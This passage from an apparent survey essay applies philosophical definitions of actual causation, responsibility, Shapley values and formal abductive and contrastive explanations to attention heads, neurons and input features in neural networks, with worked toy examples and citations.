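Lee and Bareinboim use only the structure of the model, and limit which variables we may hold. A variable is eligible only if it would keep its actual value when the candidate cause changes. X = x is then a cause of an outcome if, for some alternative value x′ and some set W of eligible variables, it meets three conditions:

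1. **Dependence.** The outcome fails when X = x′ and the variables in W take certain values, which need not be their actual ones. Changing only some of these variables could not make it fail.
2. **Production.** A path leads from X to the outcome without passing through W. Every intermediate variable on it changes, and is itself a cause of the outcome under the same definition.
3. **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions.

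In the switch case, changing S changes both L and R, so we can't hold either fixed. The train still arrives, so its arrival doesn't depend on the switch, and the switch is not a cause.

In late preemption, removing Suzy's throw changes whether each rock hits, but not whether Billy throws, so we can set Billy's throw to 0. The bottle survives if neither child throws, but removing only one throw would not have saved it. Suzy's throw also works through her rock's hitting the bottle, which is itself a cause. Asymmetry holds because, if Suzy had not thrown, changing this to a throw would only have guaranteed that the bottle shattered. Billy's throw meets the dependence condition if we hold Suzy's hit at 0, but it fails the production condition because his rock does not hit the bottle in either the actual or the altered case.

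The eligibility rule partly answers Andreas and Guenther's objection. Under this rule, we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, rather than that he throws and his rock inexplicably misses.

The table shows how Lee and Bareinboim compare their definition, productive actual causation, with earlier ones. They think the correct verdicts are that the switch is not a cause and the other two candidates are. The nondeterministic definition comes from Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025).

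| Definition | Switch | Suzy's throw | Each of two overdetermining causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl, all versions | Cause | Cause | Cause (only jointly in 2015) |
| NESS with asymmetry, no timing | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Nondeterministic | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Productive actual causation | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

### The backup's own input

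To apply the definition to the preemption network, suppose first that each head writes either 3 or 0. If the only variables are P, Q and the answer, then B = 1 is part of the fixed context. Removing P changes Q, so we can't hold Q at 0. The answer stays "Mary", so P is not a cause. The model works as a switch, where P determines whether the answer comes from P or from Q.

If B is also a variable, it is eligible because removing P doesn't change it. Setting both P and B to 0 leaves Q at 0 and gives "John", while changing either one alone still gives "Mary". P writes directly to the output, so there are no intermediate variables to check. Asymmetry holds because, if P had been 0, changing it to 3 would have guaranteed "Mary" whatever the value of B. P is therefore a cause, but B is not, because B can affect the answer only through Q, which is 0 in both the actual and the altered run.

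The network computes the same numbers under both descriptions, and every ablation has the same result. The verdict changes only because we allowed B to vary. Lee and Bareinboim accept this, and argue that any definition that rejects switches as causes must also reject P in the coarser model, since the equations are the same. They mention two other ways to recover the usual verdict in early preemption. One is to distinguish outcomes by the route that produced them, which for a network means deciding in advance which head produced the answer. The other borrows the legal doctrine that a person's voluntary act breaks the causal chain, but a backup head doesn't act voluntarily.

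So a researcher who claims that a head was not a cause because a backup would have replaced it also needs to say which variables the causal model contains. A finer model is usually available, since a backup head reads many signals that removing the head under study can't affect. But the signal added to the model must switch on only the backup. If B also switched P on, setting B to 0 would by itself give "John", and P would fail the dependence condition. This could easily happen in GPT-2 small if the name movers and their backups use the same signals. A researcher could then use a separate variable for B's signal as it reaches Q, which path patching can change without affecting P.

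Restricting the heads to two values also matters. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, warn that researchers have mostly tested definitions of actual causation on simple binary examples, which gives little assurance about neural networks. The preemption network illustrates the danger. If Q can also write 1, its silence meets all of Lee and Bareinboim's conditions for causing "Mary":

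- Setting Q to 1 and P to 0 gives a sum of 1 and the answer "John". Setting only Q to 1 leaves P at 3, and removing only P makes Q write 3, so neither change is enough alone.
- Q writes directly to the output, so production holds.
- If Q had been fixed at 1, removing P alone would have given "John". Q = 1 therefore fails the dependence condition, and asymmetry holds.

This can't be right, because changing Q from 0 to 1 only adds to the score for "Mary". The safeguard in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version would exclude it, since returning Q to 0 while P stays at 0 doesn't restore "Mary".

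Size is another obstacle. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm usually took less than a second on random models with 20 binary variables when each variable had at most three direct inputs. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can take direct input from 132 heads and 11 MLPs in earlier layers, so the method is more realistic for a small circuit than for the whole model.

### Reading what each component wrote

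Researchers who study transformers already use something close to a measure of production, called direct logit attribution. It takes what each component actually added to the residual stream at the final position and calculates how much that raised the logit margin:

share of component c = (w_c · u) / σ

Here w_c is what the component wrote, u is the direction that separates "Mary" from "John" in the output matrix (including the fixed weights of the final normalization), and σ is the number the normalization divided the stream by on this run. These shares, plus the contributions of the token embeddings and any constant terms, add up to the margin.

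In the small networks, direct logit attribution gives 3 to P and 0 to Q, 3 to each overdetermining head, and 1 to each voter. It needs only the original run. P's share is the same whether B is on or off, as Hall's intrinsicness principle requires. For the two heads that write 5 and 3 against a threshold of 4, direct logit attribution gives the smaller contributor its full 3, while NESS and Halpern's 2015 version both exclude it.

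But the method still relies on a counterfactual. With σ held fixed, a component's share is exactly what the margin would lose if that component wrote 0 and everything else stayed the same. The share is therefore the direct effect of zero ablation, and it depends on 0 being the right comparison. For example, a head that adds 2 to the margin on every prompt, including those where "John" is correct, doesn't help explain why this prompt produced "Mary", yet its share is 2, whereas under mean ablation it would be 0.

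The method also covers only the last step. If R copies P's signal to the output and P writes nothing there itself, R receives the whole share. Production is transitive, so P should count as a cause too. Attribution graphs extend the calculation to earlier steps, but only by freezing the attention patterns through which some heads act.

The comparison with physical production fails even at the last step when one component erases what another wrote. Suppose a head writes 3 in favor of "Mary", a later MLP reads this and writes −3, and another head then writes 3. Direct logit attribution gives them shares of 3, −3 and 3. With rocks, we could say that the first was knocked aside and the last hit the bottle. But the output matrix receives only the total of 3, which doesn't show which head it came from.

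## The graded view: sharing credit among many weak components

This difficulty does not arise in the vote network because no head erases what another wrote. The NESS test counts all eleven heads as causes, but it would also count all 1,001 heads in a network with a threshold of 501, where each head would matter far less. On the graded view, the better question is how much each head contributed.

### Degree of responsibility

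Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, each supporter seems less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. The paper defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

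In the vote network, we have to silence five heads before any of the others becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each head has a degree of 1/6. If five of the eleven heads had written 0 in the actual run, the sum would be 6, so each of the six active heads would have degree 1 and each silent head would have degree 0.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that the measure also describes fault tolerance. If every head has a degree of 1/6, the answer stays the same when any five heads are removed.

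P has degree 1 in the preemption network because the answer depends on P once we hold Q at 0, its actual value, and holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change. Chockler and Halpern note that we may want to exclude combinations that the equations would never produce, such as Q staying at 0 when P is off and B is on. We would then have to turn B off, and that one change would lower P's degree to 1/2 and leave Q's at 0.

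Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility they should expect to bear, given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The man with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging an attention head's responsibility over prompts would similarly hide the prompts on which it was decisive.

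### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation. To apply it to a network, we remove all n heads, restore them one at a time in a random order, and credit each head with the change in the outcome when it returns. A head's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

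Here S ranges over the groups of heads that don't include head i, and v(S) is the outcome when only the heads in S are working.

The outcome scores 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". When the heads in the vote network are restored in random order, the sixth one changes the answer and gets all the credit. Each of the eleven heads is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. If only six heads are active, the last of those six to be restored gets the credit, so each of them has a value of 1/6.

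The heads' credits in any order add up to the total change in the outcome, so their averages, the Shapley values, do too. Each head's Shapley value is therefore a share of a fixed total, and it is smaller when more heads divide the credit. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total because they measure how close each head was to being decisive, and several heads can be decisive at once. They add up to 11/6 when eleven heads are active and to 6 when six are.

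Political scientists also measure voting power, the chance that a vote is decisive. Beisbart and Bovens (2009) explain that this chance is the Banzhaf measure if we model each vote as an independent coin toss. For one of our eleven heads, it is the chance that exactly five of the other ten are active, which is 252/1,024, or about 25%. But this figure is the same whether all eleven heads were active or only six, so it describes the voting rule rather than a particular run.

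The table compares responsibility and Shapley values for each active head, and for Q in the preemption network. The fourth row adds a case in which two heads each write 3 but the threshold is 5, so the answer needs both.

| Network | Responsibility | Shapley value for the word | Shapley value for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, eleven active | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Vote, six active | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
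| Overdetermination, either head enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Both heads needed | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Preemption | P: 1, Q: 0 | P: 1/2, Q: 1/2 | P: 1.5, Q: 1.5 |

Each head's Shapley value for the word is 1/2 whether either head alone is enough or the answer needs both, whereas its responsibility differs between these cases. The Shapley value also gives Q half the credit for an answer to which it contributed nothing, because restoring Q while P is still missing makes Q write 3 and produce "Mary". If we instead restore Q to the 0 it actually wrote, P gets all the credit. So anyone who calculates a Shapley value has to decide whether to hold the backup fixed.

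Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe the same problem with SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to credit a model's prediction to its input features. In their example, a bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at her score.

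Urbaniak and colleagues propose a graded measure that averages over many choices of which variables to hold at their actual values. Halpern's definition requires only that some choice reveal a dependence. The graded measure ranks gender above credit, but without holding variables fixed, it makes the same mistake as SHAP. Averaging makes larger models manageable, though random sampling can miss a dependence that only a few choices reveal.

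Responsibility and the Shapley value both ignore the size of a contribution when the outcome is the output word. Dyrkolbotn points out that if Jane gives Bob 1% of a lethal dose and Julie gives the other 99%, Jane is a cause of his death in her own right under Halpern's 2015 definition. Each woman has responsibility 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. To recover the 1% and 99% shares, we have to take the total dose as the outcome instead of Bob's death.

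The equivalent for a network is the margin. If the heads' contributions simply add, each head's Shapley value for the margin is just what it wrote, which direct logit attribution gives after a single run. The Shapley calculation is worth its cost only when components interact. An exact calculation needs every group of heads, so researchers usually sample random orders, and each order takes 145 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. (Integrated gradients also divide a total, but by moving all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values.)

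### Is every voter in a landslide a cause?

Livengood (2013), in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios*, used elections to challenge Halpern and Pearl's definition. In the three-way race, even the losing candidate's voters count as causes of the winner's victory. In another example, Jack and Jill stay home in a district that the Republican wins easily. Jack usually votes Republican and correctly thinks his vote unnecessary. Jill usually votes Democrat but is disgusted with politics. Under the simplest causal model, both abstentions count as causes of the Republican victory, because if enough other people had switched sides, one more Democratic vote would have changed the result.

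Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, answers that the model leaves out what we know about the voters. If we fix their preferences and let them choose only whether to vote, Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not. Alternatively, we can grade causes by how normal the required contingency is. Jack voting Democrat would be much stranger than Jill doing so, so her abstention is the better cause.

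Under these replies, the supporters of a landslide winner still count as causes unless their votes were never in doubt. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) sets out the dispute over whether such supporters are causes. On the standard view in economics and political science, a vote brings about a victory only if it is pivotal, so no single vote brings about a landslide. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a vote is a partial cause if it belongs to any minimal set of votes sufficient for victory, which makes every vote for the winner a cause. Richard Tuck counts only the votes in the set that actually settled the election, such as those that first reached a majority in the count. If the winner gets 6,000 of 9,999 votes, 4,000 would have been enough, so each supporter has a two-thirds chance of having been a cause. For the eleven heads, the chance would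 be 6/11.

Goldman argues that early votes in a legislature's roll call have no priority over later ones, because the votes officially count only once everyone has voted. This reasoning fits a transformer well. Earlier layers write to the stream first, but later heads can still write against "Mary" until the output matrix reads the total. This is a reason not to say that the first six heads settled the answer and the other five came too late.

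Brennan and Sayre-McCord suspect that Goldman and Tuck's position gets much of its appeal from the word "responsibility". We hold all of a winner's supporters responsible for the result, but we can do so without thinking that each vote made a difference.

Swanson argues in *Indeterminacy in Causation* that there is sometimes no fact about whether one thing caused another, and applies this to symmetric overdetermination. Berker holds in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* that votes ground the result, meaning that they make it the case without causing it. Berker's view partly fits the margin, which is a total of the heads' contributions, because a head's 1 is part of that total much as a vote is part of a majority.

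### Factual recall and arithmetic

The best-known evidence that language models combine many partial contributions comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda's *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). They tested Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts covered ten relations, including countries, capital cities and sports. They used direct logit attribution and split each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it came from.

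They found four kinds of contributor:

- Subject heads take information from "Colosseum" and raise related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads take information from "country of" and raise the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The MLPs at the final position also raise many answers of the right type.

"Italy" ranks first because it gets support from both the subject and the relation. "Albania" ranks second and "Rome" third, which fits this account. Subject heads also act when their information is irrelevant. For example, one still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

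Chughtai and colleagues show that different kinds of component push toward the same answer, but they don't measure how much each contributes. They also counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Any shares of credit would depend on which alternative the answer is compared with. Relation heads raise "Italy" and "Spain" by similar amounts, so they contribute little to the margin between them, but they help explain why the model output "Italy" rather than "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the IOI study, which measured the margin between "Mary" and "John" and so left out whatever made the model output a name at all.

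In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a larger set of contributors in Llama3-8B and three other models. When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and late MLPs raise the scores of possible answers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the score of 158, though none of them computes it.

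About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons, spread over 16 layers, to a simple rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. So on most of these prompts, even the whole group of neurons for a rule was not a but-for cause of the answer. Disabling neurons from several of the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

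The model's mistakes also point to a weighted sum. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had, if anything, more relevant neurons. But in total, those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

These results come from older models that are weak by current standards. All four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied encode a number like 226 as one token, and they warn that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

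The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* studies a small transformer on two classification tasks. It suggests that on the simpler task the first-layer heads act as a voting ensemble, because their output weights align strongly with the direction that decides the answer. On the other task the first-layer heads barely align with that direction, and alignment appears only in the second layer. Alignment shows which way a head can push the answer, so the idea that the heads vote together remains a hypothesis.

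*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of why models prefer some numbers when any would do, found a more concentrated effect. One attention head accounted for about 82% of its layer's effect but only 36% of the whole effect under study, so whether the head looks dominant or merely important depends on which total we divide by.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that inputs contribute additively. It notes that attention layers don't learn additive models on their own, so it adds an output layer that scores each option by summing a contribution from every token position. These contributions still did not explain the decision word by word, presumably because attention had already mixed information from different words at each position. With the original output layer, removing one word at a time also estimated the exact Shapley values imperfectly, with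 an agreement score of 0.567.

### Additive contributions, votes and redundancy

Three arrangements can all look like a crowd of weak contributors, but they respond differently when we remove one.

In the first case, contributions add, and each one affects the margin. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For the number 12, the total is 0.5 and the answer is "true". Removing either circuit lowers the total to −0.5, which changes the answer because the margin was only 0.5.

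The vote network adds in the same way, but it has more votes than it needs, so removing one head lowers the margin without changing the answer.

When components are truly redundant, removing one changes neither the margin nor the answer. Examples are P in the preemption network and either of two neurons that can each push a third neuron to its maximum alone.

To tell redundancy from irrelevance, we have to remove components together and measure their cross-interaction. The cross-interaction is 3 for P and Q, but 0 for any two voting heads, whose effects add, as in an ADDER gate.

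Recording only whether the answer is right doesn't distinguish a vote from redundancy. In the arithmetic experiments, Nikankin and colleagues measured accuracy when they disabled each rule. The answers that stayed right might have had more votes than they needed, or other neurons might have increased their contributions to compensate. Nikankin and colleagues favor the first explanation, and the totals for right and wrong answers are consistent with it, but measuring the margin after each removal would test this more directly.

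### What a share leaves out

A share of 1/11 may not satisfy someone who asks why the model answered "Mary", because it doesn't show which components acted. A head with a Shapley value of 1/2 could be one of two that were both needed, one of two that were each enough, or a backup that stayed inactive.

For the vote, a defender of the graded view can reply that there is nothing more to find. All eleven heads wrote 1, and it isn't true that some six of them produced the result while the other five contributed nothing. We can still name the eleven heads together as a cause. *Plural Causes* reports that people sometimes pick out several events, rather than one, as the cause of an outcome. The shares then describe how the heads in the group compare.

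The reply doesn't work for the preemption network, where P wrote 3 and Q wrote 0. Giving each half the credit hides which one produced the output. A share is therefore safe to report only alongside what each component wrote.

Even then, equal contributors may not be equally informative. *Causality, Harm, and Elections* (Lang, 2026) discusses the 2002 French presidential election, in which Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the second round, with 16.18% of the vote to Jean-Marie Le Pen's 16.86%. Several smaller candidates had drawn votes from Jospin, and he would probably have gone through if any one of them had not run. Each candidacy would then have a degree of responsibility of 1, yet most people named Christiane Taubira's as the main cause. Lang suggests they did so because hers was the most unusual, since her party was a close ally of Jospin's and normally didn't field a candidate.

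By the same reasoning, a head that writes 1 only when "Mary" is the right answer explains more than one that writes 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation shows this difference, but equal shares give both heads the same credit.

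## Formal explanations: minimal input sets that guarantee or flip a decision

Researchers in formal explanation, a branch of computer science, look for combinations of contributors that would have been enough for an answer, and prove that they are enough. Shares of credit don't identify these combinations. The researchers usually work with a network's input features rather than its heads.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation for a single decision:

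- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. While these features keep their actual values, no change to the others can alter it.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision while all the others keep their actual values.

A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do, although a different set might have fewer members.

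Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if (x1 and x2) or x3 is true, and all three are true in the input being explained. Holding x3 true guarantees "yes". Holding x1 and x2 true also guarantees it, though neither is enough alone. The abductive explanations are therefore {x3} and {x1, x2}. Getting "no" requires making x3 and either x1 or x2 false, so the contrastive explanations are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

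Each contrastive set shares a feature with every abductive set. For example, {x1, x3} shares x3 with the first abductive set and x1 with the second. A set that overlaps every member of a collection is called a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa.

Every guaranteeing set shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If two such sets had no feature in common, we could hold the first fixed and change the second, and the decision would have to both stay the same and change. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set guarantees the decision, because the features outside it can't include a whole flipping set, so changing them can't alter the decision.

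The theorem can reveal explanations that are easy to overlook. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" if the item is long, or if it belongs to an old thread by an unknown author. It predicts "read" for a short item in a new thread by a known author, and they conclude by inspection that the only abductive explanation is {length, thread}. Changing the length alone gives "skip", and so does changing both the thread and the author, so the contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The paper therefore omits a second abductive explanation, that the item is short and by a known author.

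### From minimal sets to causes

When inputs don't affect one another, contrastive explanations are the same as causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. That definition allows other variables to be held at their actual values, but independent inputs keep those values anyway. A cause is then a set of inputs that can be changed to flip the decision, where no smaller part of the set is enough. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) states the contrastive condition in this form, with every feature outside the set fixed at its actual value.

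The table gives both kinds of explanation for the classifier and the earlier networks, with the heads treated as independent inputs that each write either their actual value or 0.

| Case | Sets that guarantee the answer | Sets that can flip it |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 and x2) or x3 | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| Two heads, both needed | Both heads | Either head |
| Overdetermination | Either head | Both heads |
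| Vote | Any six heads | Any six heads |

A feature can flip the decision by itself only if it belongs to every abductive set. So if the abductive sets have no feature in common, no single feature is a but-for cause of the decision. This kind of overdetermination doesn't require the sets to be disjoint. In the vote, any two groups of six overlap, but no head belongs to all of them.

A feature's degree of responsibility is 1/s, where s is the size of the smallest contrastive set that contains it, because we must change s − 1 other features before it becomes decisive. This gives 1/6 for each voting head and 1/2 for each feature of the small classifier.

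*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some abductive set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. Belonging to an abductive set satisfies the NESS test, and belonging to a contrastive set makes the feature part of a cause under the 2015 definition. For independent inputs, the two accounts therefore identify the same features and differ only in whether each one is a cause or part of one.

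Neither kind of explanation can distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because both depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions. Suppose a bank rejects all women without checking their credit scores, and Alice has bad credit. Her gender and her bad credit are each enough to guarantee her rejection, so each is an abductive explanation, just as if the bank had considered both.

To single out Alice's gender, Urbaniak and colleagues add a variable for failing a credit check. Alice didn't fail the check, because the bank never ran it. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. So contrastive explanations match Halpern's causes when the model contains only the inputs and the decision, but holding variables fixed can matter again once the model includes intermediate steps.

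### How a verifier finds a guaranteeing set

A researcher can check the small classifier by trying all eight inputs, but an image has far too many possible variations to check this way. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a decision stays the same for every input in a region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses regions in which each free feature can move by at most a chosen distance from its actual value.

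The verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin between the original class and its closest rival across the whole region. If the bound is above zero, the decision can't change. Otherwise, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier picks a ReLU, a neuron that outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and analyzes its "on" and "off" states separately. Each half allows a tighter bound. The verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof, an input that changes the decision, or no time left, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

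The simplest way to build an abductive explanation is to hold every feature fixed, then try freeing them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, the feature stays free; otherwise the researcher fixes it again. On the small classifier, this method returns {x1, x2} if it tests x3 first and {x3} if it tests either of the others first. Greedy searches for circuits in GPT-2 small had the same arbitrary dependence on order.

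Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should tell us. We also can't test the features separately and then free all those that pass. In the small classifier, freeing x1 or x3 alone cannot change the answer, but freeing both can change it to "no".

A researcher can use hitting sets to find the smallest guaranteeing set. Suppose the only contrastive set found so far is {x1, x3}. The smallest sets that hit it are {x1} and {x3}. If the researcher holds only x1 fixed, the verifier finds a counterexample in which x2 and x3 are false, which gives the second contrastive set, {x2, x3}. The smallest set that hits both is {x3}, and it guarantees "yes". No smaller set could, because every guaranteeing set must hit every contrastive set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks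 within Reactive Systems* (2023), this method is often more efficient than searching directly for the smallest explanation.

The difficulty of finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision depends on how the network combines its inputs. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds up the results. Letting a feature vary can then reduce the margin by only a certain amount, whatever the other features do. We can free the features with the smallest possible reductions first and stop before the total reduction exceeds the margin. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that this advantage disappears in general once the small networks can each read several features, even if that number has a fixed limit. Finding the smallest set can then take exponentially many calls to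 the verifier.

They make the search efficient again by using a stricter test, in which each small network can read a different value for any feature that isn't held fixed. In their example, two small networks read x2. When x2 is 0 they output −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so x2 makes no difference. But if the first network reads 0 and the second reads 1, the total is −4, so we have to hold x2 fixed to pass the stricter test. Any set of features that passes this test also guarantees the decision in the ordinary sense, but it may include features that matter only in combinations that can't occur. Freezing parts of a transformer raises the same worry. On nine benchmarks, the explanations were still much smaller than those of the standard methods.

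De Palma and colleagues report that researchers have computed provably minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. They tried the standard method on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing a minute for each query. It took about four hours per image on average, and the explanations included 452 of the 784 pixels. The method kept every one of those pixels because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample, so none had been shown to matter.

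Their alternative lets unresolved pixels vary during later queries. On the same images, this took about 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, leaving 249 unresolved. These results are harder to interpret because a counterexample may also change unresolved pixels. Such a counterexample shows that a pixel can matter in combination with the unresolved ones, but that pixel might be irrelevant if the unresolved ones kept their actual values.

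Boumazouza and colleagues instead use quick, approximate bounds to free many features at once. They add up the worst effect each feature could have, and free the whole group if the total can't change the decision. They believe this produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The features left fixed guarantee the decision, but a more exact verifier might be able to free some of them.

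All of these guarantees depend on how far the features are allowed to change. If no change within the chosen distance can flip the decision, the empty set is an abductive explanation, and the analysis finds no cause. With a larger distance, it may find many causes for the same image.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Treating a loan applicant's features as independent is a poor assumption. In the example from Strobel and colleagues, a network takes five yes-or-no features: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure, and having a guarantor. Income affects expenses, both affect cashflow, and cashflow and the guarantor affect exposure. One applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives this applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk.

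Changing expenses to low lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow doesn't change the classification, because the equations for this applicant then produce unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. Exposure is a backup, like head Q in the preemption network. If we hold exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

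Strobel and colleagues calculate responsibility from the number of features held fixed, which gives expenses a degree of 1 and cashflow 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both a degree of 1, because it doesn't count holding a feature at its actual value as a change.

This applicant has only one minimal guaranteeing set, high expenses together with negative cashflow. Strobel and colleagues think the two causes are more informative, because the set doesn't show that changing either feature can be enough to flip the decision. But if we know that it is the only such set, we can infer this from the hitting-set theorem.

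Dependencies between features matter more for a second applicant, who has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. If the features were independent, changing any two of income, expenses and exposure would lower the classification, but changing only one would not. With the dependencies included, the lack of high income is a cause by itself, because a high income would also have meant low expenses for this applicant. Expenses and exposure are still a joint cause, with cashflow held fixed.

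To find all the causes, the algorithm has to consider which features to change and which to hold. It handles many combinations together:

1. Take a candidate set, starting with the smallest, and switch its features to their opposite values. Skip any set that contains a cause already found.
2. Leave open whether each remaining feature stays at its actual value or responds to the change. Work out the range of values it could take, and pass these ranges through the causal equations and the network to get a range of scores.
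3. If every score in the range leaves the classification unchanged, discard all these combinations at once. If every score changes it, the candidate is a cause.
4. If the range includes both, choose one undecided feature and consider separately the cases where it stays fixed and where it responds.

With a limit of three minutes per case, the algorithm finished every test on models with up to 28 features, where there can be 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of causes and fixed features. Checking the combinations one by one failed at 22 or more features. In tests with ten features, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely affected the running time. The main obstacle is thus the number of features, whereas verifiers for images are limited by the number of neurons. The method also requires every feature to be binary.

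In these tests on artificial models, 68.7% of predictions had several minimal causes, 13.0% had one, and 18.3% had none. The causes were often large, and only 59.4% contained eight features or fewer. A user who asks for a single short explanation will often miss most of the other causes.

In the case study of the food assistance programme SNAP, a network flags households whose benefits may contain an error. Ten of its 20 input features follow from the other ten under the programme's rules. The flagged households in the test data had 11 distinct profiles. Treating all 20 features as independent raised the median number of causes per profile from 23 to 50. Strobel and colleagues call 14.9% of the causes found under this independence assumption spurious.

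They call a set "spurious" if the prediction no longer changes once the ten derived features respond. But the 2015 definition they adopt lets us hold the derived features at their actual values, which gives the network the same input that changed its prediction in the independent analysis. Every "spurious" set therefore meets the dependence condition, so it is either a cause or contains a smaller cause. The 14.9% is better read as the share of suggested changes that wouldn't work for a real household, because its derived features would respond.

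The independent model is the right one for asking which inputs led to the output, because changing one of the 20 numbers the network reads doesn't change the other 19. The dependencies created by the programme's rules matter when we ask which of the household's circumstances led to the output.

### Independent pixels

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2025) computes several actual causes of one image classification by querying the classifier repeatedly, without looking inside it. This allows for overdetermination, since a photograph may contain two regions that are each enough for the same label. Strobel and colleagues also object that this method assumes independent features.

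The objection seems weaker for pixels than for loan applications. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because they show the same object, but one pixel's value doesn't cause the next one's. If we change one pixel in a file, the others stay the same, so independence accurately describes what happens when we intervene.

If a researcher covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the classifier may respond to the square as well as to the loss of what was underneath. Zero ablation of an attention head can cause the same problem. Modelling the pixels as dependent wouldn't solve this unless the model of those dependencies also supplied a natural replacement for the covered region.

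### Proofs about circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same methods to a network's internal components. They keep the components of a proposed circuit working, patch the rest, and look for three guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody tested.
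- **Patching robustness.** The output stays close whatever values the patched components take, out of all those they could produce on a region of inputs.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no superfluous components.

For the first two, they join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

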